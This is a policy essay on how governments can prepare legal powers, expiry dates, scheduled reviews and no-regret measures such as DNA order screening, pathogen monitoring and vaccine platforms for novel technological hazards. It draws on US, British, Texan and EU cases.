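An American agency that relies on broad wording now takes a larger legal risk than it did a few years ago. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

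A 1944 public health statute lets US federal officials make rules that they judge necessary to stop diseases from spreading between states. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to halt evictions, arguing that people who lost their homes would spread COVID-19. The Supreme Court blocked the policy in August 2021, almost a year after it began, because the justices thought the statute concerned measures such as quarantine and disinfection rather than evictions.

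The tariff case of February 2026 followed a similar course. President Trump had declared emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and imposed tariffs on most of America's trading partners. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs, and the Court held that it did not authorise them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the major questions doctrine as central to that decision. The customer who challenged the Anthropic order also relied on the doctrine.

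In both cases, the policy had been in force for about a year before the Court stopped it. The weak legal basis therefore did not prevent a fast response, but it made the response temporary. The courts still accept delegation in general. Even in *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion within set limits, and in 2025 it rejected a claim that Congress had handed over too much power in a telephone subsidy programme. *Touby* also remains good law. A power is legally safest when its text clearly covers both the hazard and the measure.

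The First Amendment's protection of speech is an additional obstacle to orders against publishing research. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Even if the courts upheld a ban on publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, the ban could fail because someone published the sequence elsewhere.

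### Speed, fit, legitimacy and durability

| | Broad emergency power | Detailed advance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks after officials decide to act | Immediate if the rule covers the hazard, otherwise years |
| Fit | Officials can respond to what they see, using whatever tools the law gives them | Good only if the drafters foresaw the hazard |
| Legitimacy | Officials choose the restriction and legislators vote later, if at all | Legislators debated the restriction itself |
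| Durability | Weeks or months, and less if a court finds the power overstretched | Lasts until repeal, sometimes long after it is useful |

An invented example shows how these qualities combine. Suppose a legislature needs 48 months to pass a new law once a hazard appears. A detailed rule works immediately if it covers the hazard, but has a 60% chance of missing it. An emergency order takes one month, and there is a 40% chance that a court will strike it down a year later. The table gives the average number of months without an effective measure, both in this case and when the rule has only a 10% chance of missing the hazard.

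| Approach | Chance of a miss 0.6 | Chance of a miss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule alone | 0.6 × 48 = 28.8 | 0.1 × 48 = 4.8 |
| Emergency power alone | 1 + 0.4 × 35 = 15 | 15 |
| Rule, with the power as a fallback | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 |

The emergency power is better than an advance rule if the rule will probably fit the problem poorly, and worse if the rule will probably fit well. Having both is best, however likely the rule is to fit. If the legislature could finish its new law within 13 months, the emergency power would leave a gap of only one month, whatever the court decided. The fentanyl ban suggests that legislatures may take longer, because a working temporary order removes much of the pressure to replace it.

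The example leaves out abuse, the main reason to hesitate about broad powers. Officials cannot easily turn a detailed rule against a political opponent, even if the rule is foolish. The June order raised suspicion of abuse because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that nobody could tell whether safety or hostility had motivated the order. A fair decision under a broad power can look like punishment if no written finding explains it.

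### Rising majorities for renewal

Several designs try to keep the speed of an emergency power while reducing its danger. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed one of the best known in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two months by a simple majority. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, and 80 from then on. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to lead the committees overseeing the emergency.

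After about six months, a minority of just over 20 percent could therefore end the emergency. The government would have to keep its opponents convinced, which would give it a reason to share evidence and drop measures it no longer needs. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which parliament can extend an emergency once by a majority vote and after that only with 60 percent support.

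Requiring a rising majority could let a minority end measures that are still necessary, and a pandemic lasts longer than the shock of a single attack. British experience is mildly reassuring. In March 2021, a year after passing the Coronavirus Act, the House of Commons voted to keep its temporary powers by 484 to 76, or 86 percent of those voting. But when the main parties agree this broadly, the threshold provides little restraint. In a more divided legislature, an opposition might demand unrelated concessions. The rising majority therefore suits restrictions on the general public better than a ban on a few dangerous experiments, because such a ban places no burden on most people and its lapse could do great harm.

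### Orders drafted beforehand

Officials can also write the orders in advance, so that in an emergency the government only has to decide whether to issue them. The Coronavirus Act passed quickly partly because civil servants had already drafted a Pandemic Flu Bill. But the government never published that draft, and Parliament had no chance to examine it before the crisis, according to a parliamentary committee's findings reported by WiredGov. American presidents have kept secret draft orders for national emergencies since the 1950s, and Congress has likewise had little chance to examine them.

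The committee wanted future drafts to go to Parliament before anyone needs them. A stronger version would have legislators debate and approve the text, leaving blanks for the hazard, the places affected and the dates. A draft might order laboratories to stop a named kind of experiment, secure their samples and report what they hold. The minister could fill in the blanks within hours, and a court would know that the legislature had accepted this particular measure.

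Drafting in advance works best for measures that many hazards would require. An order to secure samples would be useful for almost any organism, whereas detailed rules about schools and hospitals depend on how a disease spreads. The commission at the Bingham Centre accepted that even a well-designed framework may need more legislation for unforeseen events.

### Powers limited to a hazard class

Temporary drug scheduling gives the DEA an emergency power limited by subject. It can act quickly against an unknown drug, but it cannot use that power to close a newspaper. Rasser proposes a similar limit for AI. A new agency would examine a credible and urgent threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. An independent check would follow, with a written finding due within 30 days. If the government missed a deadline, the order would lapse, and companies could take the agency to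 court.

The agency would also have options between doing nothing and ordering a complete shutdown. It might require a repair and monitoring for a small flaw, and restrict who could use the model for a more serious one. The June order offered no such intermediate options. For dangerous biology, the corresponding steps might be closer inspection, a pause in one line of experiments, and closure of the laboratory.

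A legislature could build such a power from parts that governments have already tried. It would define the class by effect, for instance organisms that can spread between people and cause severe disease. The agency would have to publish its reasons, as the DEA does, but waiting 30 days before the order would be too long for a contagious organism, so that period should come after it. Possession of samples could remain legal for laboratories that register them, much as Britain spares drug users from prosecution. Researchers would need a quick way to get a licence to study the organism, and a way to have it removed from the list if it proved harmless.

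A government could keep a general power like the one in the 2004 Act, with its 30-day limit, for hazards outside the class, and use it only until the legislature defined a new class.

Fast decisions also depend on work done before the emergency. Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. The American centre that would provide the agency's technical staff has about 30 people. An agency with no earlier assessments and too few specialists would have to rely on whoever brought the alarming report, as the Commerce Department apparently did in June.

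## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Legislators who write a rule or grant a power before they know the hazard will get some of it wrong, so they need a way to correct it later. Sunset clauses and review clauses both provide one, though only a sunset clause ends the law if nobody acts. Under *planned adaptation*, the government sets a date for revising the rule and funds studies that should be ready by then.

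The usual example of scheduled review is the US Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, and industry disputed the two large health studies behind them. Congress then paid for a research programme, and an independent institute reanalysed the data from both studies and largely confirmed the results in 2000. The EPA cut the daily limit by almost half at the next revision, which was due in 2002 but came in 2006, after health groups had sued over the delay.

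A law on laboratory containment could work the same way. Legislators would fund tests of filters and protective suits now and ask for the results a year before the revision. This helps only if research can answer the open question in time and somebody can enforce the deadline.

### One round of reviews in Texas

Texas has run the best-documented sunset system since 1977. As the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains, state law abolishes most of the agencies it covers on a fixed date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for another 12 years. The schedule covers 134 bodies, about 22 of them every two years. Ten legislators and two members of the public sit on the commission. The present round runs as follows:

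1. In September 2025 the commission published the list of agencies under review, with each agency's evaluation of itself.
2. Staff examine each agency, starting with whether Texas still needs it. They take comments in confidence at this stage, so that employees and companies can speak freely. This work takes three to eight months per agency, according to the commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?*
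3. The staff publish their recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing and votes on them at a second meeting. It must finish by January 2027.
4. Between January and June 2027, the legislature debates a bill for each agency and can change or drop the recommendations.
5. If the bill fails, the agency has up to a year to wind down, unless the legislature moves its work elsewhere.

In the previous round, the staff found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in critical functions. The legislature let the commission expire in 2025 by not passing the bill to continue it. A separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department and ordered another limited review for 2028–29. A legislature could likewise close a safety agency that performs badly and transfer its duties to another body.

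Abolition is an uncommon result of a sunset review. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, after 603 reviews since 1977, the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 percent) and merged or transferred another 54 (9 percent). Reviews more often lead to changes in how an agency or programme works, and the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations since 2001.

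The commission also credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue, or $17 for every dollar it has received since 1985. The commission calculated these figures itself, and they include forecasts. The latest round should save about $135 million over five years, but this depends on an estimate that shorter waits for prison rehabilitation programmes will save $147 million.

Regular reviews can also miss old law for a long time. Texas's sunset process was already four decades old when a review in 2018–19 led the state to cut the number of alcohol licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Until then, the state's alcohol rules had been largely unchanged since 1935.

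### Evidence on growth and on votes

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt published the most ambitious study of sunset laws in 2025. Using data from 1963 to 2021, they compared economic output per person in American states that adopted the laws with output in states that had not, before and after adoption. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with a rise in output of about 27 percent, or $9,000 per person, within ten years.

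That is hard to believe. It would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade, while Texas reports total savings of less than 0.05 percent of a single year's state output. Sunset laws might also help by removing burdensome rules, but a boom that happened to favour the adopting states would produce the same pattern. The estimate also becomes meaningfully smaller when Jones and Quandt leave out poorly matched states, and some groups of adopters show losses. The description they deposited with their data, *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), gives a different figure of 59.8 percent, or $14,000.

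They also used a second method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path before adoption. With this method, only Tennessee, which puts expiry dates on rules as well as agencies, showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 a person. Earlier studies had found no improvement in efficiency and no difference in spending, and several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a policy institute, which is another reason to want an independent replication. Output per person is also a poor measure for safety rules, because dropping one could raise output until an accident happens.

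Supporters of expiry dates also expect them to win votes, because opponents know they will get a second chance. An earlier study of Congress suggested that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. But legislators may add the clauses to bills that would have passed anyway, so *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested the idea with an experiment. Each of 1,639 American adults saw a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with public insurance. The law was randomly given a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and either no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

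The expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. This difference is less certain than the lack of an overall effect, because it comes from subgroups of a sample that Underhill and Ayres had split among 18 versions, with roughly 90 people each. Legislators, who bargain for a living, may also respond differently from the public. A government that adds an expiry date to an advance rule should do so because it expects to learn something, as the date may not win over any opponents.

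### The case for and against temporary law

The law professor Jacob Gersen made the main argument for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that governments should, by default, respond to newly recognised risks with temporary laws. Legislators know least then and are most likely to overreact, so they should decide again once they know more. The case for waiting is similar, but a temporary law gives the public some protection in the meantime.

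Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, would presume the opposite. Congress writes its own procedures and can ignore them, so an expiry date does not force it to deliberate. Each renewal also lets legislators extract new contributions and favours from the groups that want it, while companies and agencies cannot plan beyond the date. Her main evidence comes from tax law. Fewer than two dozen minor tax provisions had expiry dates in the early 1990s, but a congressional list for 2009 to 2020 contained 251. Many had expiry dates because a tax cut looks cheaper in the official estimates if it formally ends.

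Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments, so she and Gersen may not disagree much about rules for a new pathogen. Her point about planning still applies, because a laboratory has less reason to install expensive equipment if the rule requiring it may expire in three years.

### The end of the chemical facility programme

Neither of them discusses at length the possibility that a law might expire even though nearly every legislator wants to keep it, as happened in the United States in 2023.

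Congress first authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, to stop terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. Officials screened more than 40,000 sites and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards but could choose how, and inspectors checked them. From 2015 the government also compared the names of employees and visitors with its terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see.

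The programme always had an expiry date, which Congress had repeatedly extended. In 2020 the president signed a three-year extension one day before the deadline, according to HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it by two more years. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no senator objects, and Rand Paul objected on 26 July. The Senate then left for its summer recess, and the programme ended on 28 July.

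Paul argued that the rules burdened business, kept small firms out of the industry and duplicated other programmes. He had some evidence of duplication. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that auditors compared the programme with eight others in 2021 and found some overlap with six. They also found that exemptions from the programme left possible gaps. Those findings were a good reason to amend the law, but because it had an expiry date, one objection was enough to end it.

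Inspections, enforcement and watchlist checks stopped immediately. Four months later Kelly Murray, who had run the programme, described the effects in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023). Inspectors had been visiting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had since acquired dangerous chemicals and that companies had given about 36,000 people access without a watchlist check. She was not a neutral source, because she was campaigning for renewal, but most of these figures follow directly from the programme's earlier workload.

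The programme had still not resumed when the Government Accountability Office examined the lapse in September 2026. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, the watchlist checks had cost about $500,000 a year and had covered some 500,000 people, 13 of whom were on the list. At that rate, the 36,000 unchecked people would have included about one person on the list. Being on the list does not prove that someone is planning an attack, and nobody can say how much the lapse has raised the risk. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that several years without one would be likely with or without the programme.

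The damage has also become harder to undo, and officials would have to rebuild much of the programme if Congress revived the law. Wider job cuts in 2025 reduced the agency's active chemical security staff from 214 to 52 within a year. The agency never assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily use. GAO recommended that the agency work out how to offer voluntary watchlist checks, but the Department of Homeland Security declined.

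A wind-down year like the one in Texas would not have been enough time for Congress to act, since Congress has now had more than three years. But the year would have given companies time to adjust and officials time to preserve their records.

### Powers that outlast their emergency

Expiry dates have been much less effective at ending some powers that governments wanted to keep. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, section 215, which let investigators demand business records. That section did not lapse until March 2020.

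For much of that time the government used section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, through a leak. An official oversight board then reported that it could find no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

The renewals before 2013 were poor reviews because most of the people debating the power did not know how the government used it. A dangerous-pathogen law would have the same weakness if officials kept the evidence secret. Before each vote, an independent reviewer with access to the secret material would have to tell legislators how often officials had used the power and with what result.

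The two American cases differ in who cared about renewal. A president and several security agencies pressed for the surveillance powers, and few legislators wanted to be blamed for the next attack. The chemical programme had wide support, but nobody would delay other business to save it. Expiry dates are therefore more likely to end safeguards that nobody will fight for than powers that their holders value.

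Congress often avoids both outcomes by passing short extensions with little review. A stopgap measure is keeping a law on sharing information about cyberattacks in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Another extended the EPA's authority to charge fees for reviewing chemicals in September (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

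### Review clauses in eight European laws

The European Union mostly prefers review clauses to expiry dates. Schrepel compared the eight main digital laws that the Union adopted between 2022 and 2024 and found that nearly all of them require reviews, typically every three to five years. The AI Act also requires a yearly check of its lists of high-risk uses and banned practices.

Only two of the eight laws, the AI Act and one on semiconductor production, define indicators for judging whether the law is working. The others mostly require the European Commission to evaluate their effects but don't define what would count as failure. Only the Commission can start a formal revision. National regulators, who see the problems first, can only advise it.

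Schrepel would let member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand a review. He would also require the reviewer either to propose a change or to give reasons for making none. This requirement would take little effort to meet and would suit almost any law. The power to demand a review would help less than it seems to, because under the EU treaties only the Commission can propose most legislation. Member states could therefore force a review but not a bill. Schrepel's survey covers what the laws require on paper, and most of them are too recent to show whether their reviews lead to better rules.

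### Review cycles when research speeds up

A review interval that suits the current pace of research becomes too long if research accelerates. If a field starts moving k times as fast, an interval of T years spans k × T years of change at the old pace. The table applies this to the intervals above.

| Interval | At today's pace | 2 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law reviewed every 4 years | 4 years | 8 | 40 |
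| US air quality standard, 5 years | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Texas agency, 12 years | 12 | 24 | 120 |
| One Texas round, 21 months | 1.75 | 3.5 | 17.5 |

If science moved at ten times its earlier pace, a law reviewed every four years would go through forty years' worth of change between reviews, roughly the gap between the science of 1986 and that of 2026. The tenfold column fits computational design better than laboratory work, which present evidence suggests will speed up less. A rule on laboratory ventilation might therefore need review only somewhat more often, while a rule on protein-design software would need it far more often.

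Reviews take time, which limits how far the cycle can be shortened. To keep the change between reviews to four years' worth, the EU would have to repeat them every 4.8 months. Texas would have to review each agency about every 14 months, but one round takes 21 months. AI could shorten the staff work, but hearings and votes would still need people.

The number of votes a legislature can hold is the tighter limit. A law that expired every 4.8 months would need two and a half renewals a year. Eleven such laws would need 27.5 renewals a year, more than the 27 bills that became law in the United States in 2023. Very short sunsets would cause laws to lapse by accident or be renewed automatically, without much thought in either case.

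### Reviews that start with an event

A legislature can instead tie the review to events. The law might require a review whenever the longest piece of DNA that a commercial machine can make has quadrupled since the last one. If that length doubles every year, reviews happen every two years. If it starts doubling every three months, they happen every six months, without the legislature having to vote again.

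False alarms matter less for triggers that start a review than for those that close laboratories, since an unnecessary review wastes only some staff time. The threshold can be low, so a single report of a serious accident could be enough. But indicators show only the changes their designers thought of, and none of the usual ones would have shown the drafters of the AI Act that chatbots were coming. It is safer to require a review on a fixed date or after a listed event, whichever comes first, and to let an independent body call one for other reasons.

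Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, proposes making a rule's fate depend on what a review finds. Each American agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would periodically compare the actual costs and benefits of the agency's most economically significant rules. If a rule's costs exceeded its benefits, the agency would have to withdraw it, change it or justify it again. The rule would stay in force throughout, so a blocked vote could not end it by accident. Manns suggests starting with a pilot study.

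For ordinary regulation, a scheduled review seems better than a fixed expiry date, because officials know far more about a rule's effects after several years than when they wrote it. But counting events is a poor way to review rules against rare disasters. Suppose a rule removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe. Even without the rule, there would be a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years, so a reviewer who counts events will find plenty of costs and no benefits. For such rules, the reviewer should look at near misses, inspection results and tests of the safeguards. The reviewer also has to be independent, which is not guaranteed. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

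### Choosing what happens if nobody votes

Legislatures sometimes fail to act for reasons unrelated to the law in question, so the default deserves as much care as the date. Let q be the probability that the law is still worth having when the date arrives, L the yearly loss if a useful law lapses, and K the yearly cost of keeping a useless one. If the legislature is equally likely to miss the vote in either case, lapse is the better default when

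(1 − q) × K > q × L

Suppose a safety rule costs laboratories 20 units a year (K) and prevents an expected 1,000 units of harm if the hazard is real. Letting the rule lapse is better only if the chance that it is still needed is below about 2 percent. For a power to detain people or search their records, K also includes the harm from abuse of that power. If K is 1,000 units, equal to the harm the power prevents, lapse is the better default whenever the power is more likely than not to be no longer needed.

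Duties that protect the public should normally continue until the legislature repeals them, with reviews that the government must respond to. Coercive powers should normally lapse unless the legislature renews them, perhaps by a larger majority each time, as Ackerman proposed. Many laws contain both, and a legislature can set a different default for each part. In a law on dangerous pathogens, for example, registration and inspection would continue while the minister's power to close laboratories expired.

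It also matters who can grant an extension. A 2025 executive order directs American energy regulators to add conditional expiry dates to certain rules, with extensions of up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission first set 5 December 2026 as the expiry date for various rules, then withdrew part of the change. It was still completing a further rule about a month before that date, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026). An agency can renew a rule faster than a legislature can, but it can also let a safeguard expire by doing nothing, without a vote by elected representatives.

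The expiry clock for a conditional rule should start on the day the rule takes effect. If it starts when the legislature passes the law, the rule may expire before its trigger is met, and a temporary ban may end just as the technology becomes practical, as the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons did. Until the rule takes effect, a periodic review is enough to check that the indicator still measures the right thing and that the position of the official who must certify it still exists.

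## Measures that help whichever hazard comes first

A review can correct a rule aimed at the wrong hazard, but usually only after the mistake has done some damage. Some preparations carry less of this risk because they would be useful against several hazards. Watney applies this idea to AI policy in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* and compares such preparations to a fire extinguisher, which people buy without expecting a fire.

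### No regret, low regret and bets

A *no-regret measure* is a preparation worth its cost whichever of the considered hazards arrives, and even if none does. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and a fire extinguisher doesn't meet it, because someone whose house never burns gets nothing for the money. A fire extinguisher is a *low-regret measure*, which costs a little if nothing happens and saves a lot if something does. A bet on a single hazard pays off well if that hazard arrives and loses money otherwise.

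The table gives invented figures for four measures. Each figure is the harm prevented plus any everyday benefit, minus the cost, so doing nothing scores zero.

| Measure | Engineered pathogen | Novel toxic chemical | Self-replicating material | No new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | +150 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Vaccine platform | +300 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Cleaner indoor air | +200 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
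| Incident reporting and reserve staff | +80 | +80 | +60 | −10 |

Cleaner air is the only no-regret measure here, because it reduces ordinary illness by enough to pay for itself. Reporting and reserve staff are low-regret. The vaccine platform and screening are both bets that the hazard will be a pathogen, but screening is much cheaper.

### Minimax regret

Suppose the government can afford only one of the four measures. A measure's *regret* is the difference between what it achieves and what the best measure would have achieved in the same situation. If a pathogen arrives, for example, a government that chose cleaner air gains 200 units and could have gained 300, so the regret is 100. The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

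| Largest regret | All four futures | Pathogen left out | Pathogen or no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA order screening | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| Vaccine platform | 120 | 120 | **50** |
| Cleaner indoor air | **100** | 70 | 100 |
| Incident reporting and reserve staff | 220 | **20** | 220 |

Cleaner air ranks first if the government considers all four futures. Reporting and reserve staff rank first if it leaves out the pathogen, and the vaccine platform ranks first if it considers only the pathogen. Whoever lists the hazards therefore has a great deal of influence over which measure ranks first.

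The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it can be applied when nobody can estimate them, but it also ignores any good estimates that exist. For example, if each new hazard had a 1 percent chance of arriving, cleaner air would be the only one of the four measures with a positive expected value.

It also has a stranger flaw, because adding an option that nobody should pick can change the choice between two others. Suppose somebody proposes a stock of antidotes that would gain 260 units against the chemical and lose 20 in every other case. Their largest regret is 320, so the government shouldn't choose them. But they raise the best possible result against the chemical, which raises the largest regret for cleaner air to 250, so the government should now choose reporting and reserve staff.

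### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called *robust decision making*, which relies less on a single table. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to reduce them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

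RAND researchers used the method on the long-term plan of a water agency in Southern California. The plan failed mainly in cases where rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank and less water seeped into the ground. Knowing this, the agency could start saving more water immediately and postpone expensive construction until it saw signs of those conditions.

The method would show how easily the first result in the invented table could change. If the vaccine platform gained more than 320 units against a pathogen instead of 300, it would replace cleaner air as the minimax choice. Officials could then concentrate on estimating that figure. But a computer can vary only the factors that analysts put into the model, so the method is better at handling uncertain numbers than at finding hazards nobody has imagined.

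### Monitoring for unknown pathogens

*Pathogen-agnostic monitoring* reads all the genetic material in a sample, which can come from sewage or from patients, whereas ordinary tests look for one organism at a time. It then compares the material with known organisms or looks for sequences that are rapidly becoming more common.

Testing sewage can give early warning of an outbreak. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children extra vaccine doses before anyone in the city was paralysed. But they were looking for polio, and finding an unknown virus takes much more sequencing.

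Suppose that one in ten million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from a virus when 1 percent of residents catch it in a week. If analysts need 100 of those fragments to notice the virus, they have to read a billion fragments in total. By reading ten billion, they could notice it when only 0.1 percent of residents catch it in a week. If infections double every week, this tenfold increase in sequencing would detect the virus just over three weeks earlier.

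Testing patients covers fewer people, but their samples contain far more of the pathogen. In 2023 Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues estimated that a network covering about 30 percent of American emergency visits would probably detect a virus like the one behind COVID-19 after about ten emergency patients and 79 infections nationwide. They estimated that building the network and running it for a year would cost $400 million to $800 million. The detection estimate comes from a model rather than a trial, and a virus that spread for weeks before making anyone ill would spread much further before the network detected it.

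Britain has started on a smaller scale. A scheme there sequences samples from patients with severe respiratory infections, often within six hours, and in December 2024 the government announced that it would grow from ten hospitals to as many as 30. The United States still has large gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the country's system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

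This kind of monitoring has an everyday use in tracking influenza and drug-resistant bacteria. It does not help against chemicals, and it would miss an organism whose genetic material ordinary sequencing enzymes cannot read, such as a mirror bacterium, which is built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

### Air and protective equipment

Filters and ventilation remove airborne particles whatever organism they carry. Ultraviolet lamps damage microbes directly. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. The air infected 35 percent of the animals when the ward's ultraviolet lamps were off and 9.5 percent when they were on. Results among people are less impressive. A randomised trial in four Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet lamps in its main comparison, a difference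 that chance could explain. Lamps in a few rooms can't prevent the infections that residents catch elsewhere.

Of these measures, air filters come closest to being worth having even if no hazard arrives, because they also remove smoke and pollen. But they use energy and need maintenance, so they are probably worth the money in crowded, badly ventilated buildings but not everywhere. They also do little against a gas unless they contain a material that absorbs it.

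Reusable respirators protect against a similar range of hazards. One mask can last for years, and its wearer can fit one cartridge for particles and another for many industrial gases. Nobody would know at first whether the cartridge worked against an unfamiliar gas.

### Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order, and some laboratories own machines that print it. Screening software compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, while the supplier checks who the customer is. This makes it harder to build a pathogen without having a sample of it.

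American rules became much stricter on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and printing machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
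- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New printing machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy appeared 15 months after the deadline in the president's order and takes full effect only in October 2027. That is slow for a measure that both parties and major suppliers support. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration could revise it. Bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market. NTI wants a merged bill that would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year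 and review them every two years.

The biologists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA but point to gaps. Kevin Esvelt worries that a buyer could stay below the length limit by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall notes that there are other ways to alter DNA, and that the rules leave out DNA printing machines already in use. Drew Endy says NIST has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of funding.

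Screening software has improved. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had rewritten to look unfamiliar. Two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent, because comparing sequences with known dangers becomes less effective as AI designs move further from anything in nature.

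European law is further behind, and its proposed biotechnology safeguards have so far moved more slowly than its proposals to make biotechnology easier. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation, would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products of concern, according to BILL's legislative summary. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that in June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive that amends the rules on genetically modified microorganisms, but held only a first debate on the regulation. The regulation was still a proposal in October, according to the European Parliament Intergroup on Cancer and Rare Diseases' *Expert Dialogue on the EU Biotech Act*. In November the European Parliament voted to loosen the rules on releasing modified microorganisms, a change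 that the campaign group Save Our Seeds opposes in *GM microbes* (2026).

American rules may still spread abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep it hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. That matters because up to a fifth of suppliers could still skip screening even if the first target were met.

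Screening is cheap compared with a pandemic, but it covers only one route to one kind of hazard. In the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (S. 3741), the sponsors themselves call screening a stopgap while the government develops a wider framework.

### The 100 Days Mission

A *vaccine platform* is a method of making vaccines in which only one component changes from disease to disease. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

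Britain authorised the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Design took up little of that time. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer after 65 days, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the rest. Faster design by AI would therefore save little time unless trial networks and factories were also ready.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants researchers to develop prototype vaccines for about 25 virus families in advance, and it funds much of this work. When a new virus from one of those families appeared, researchers could adapt the prototype and rely partly on the prototype's existing safety data. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan. One modelling study estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have saved about 8 million lives.

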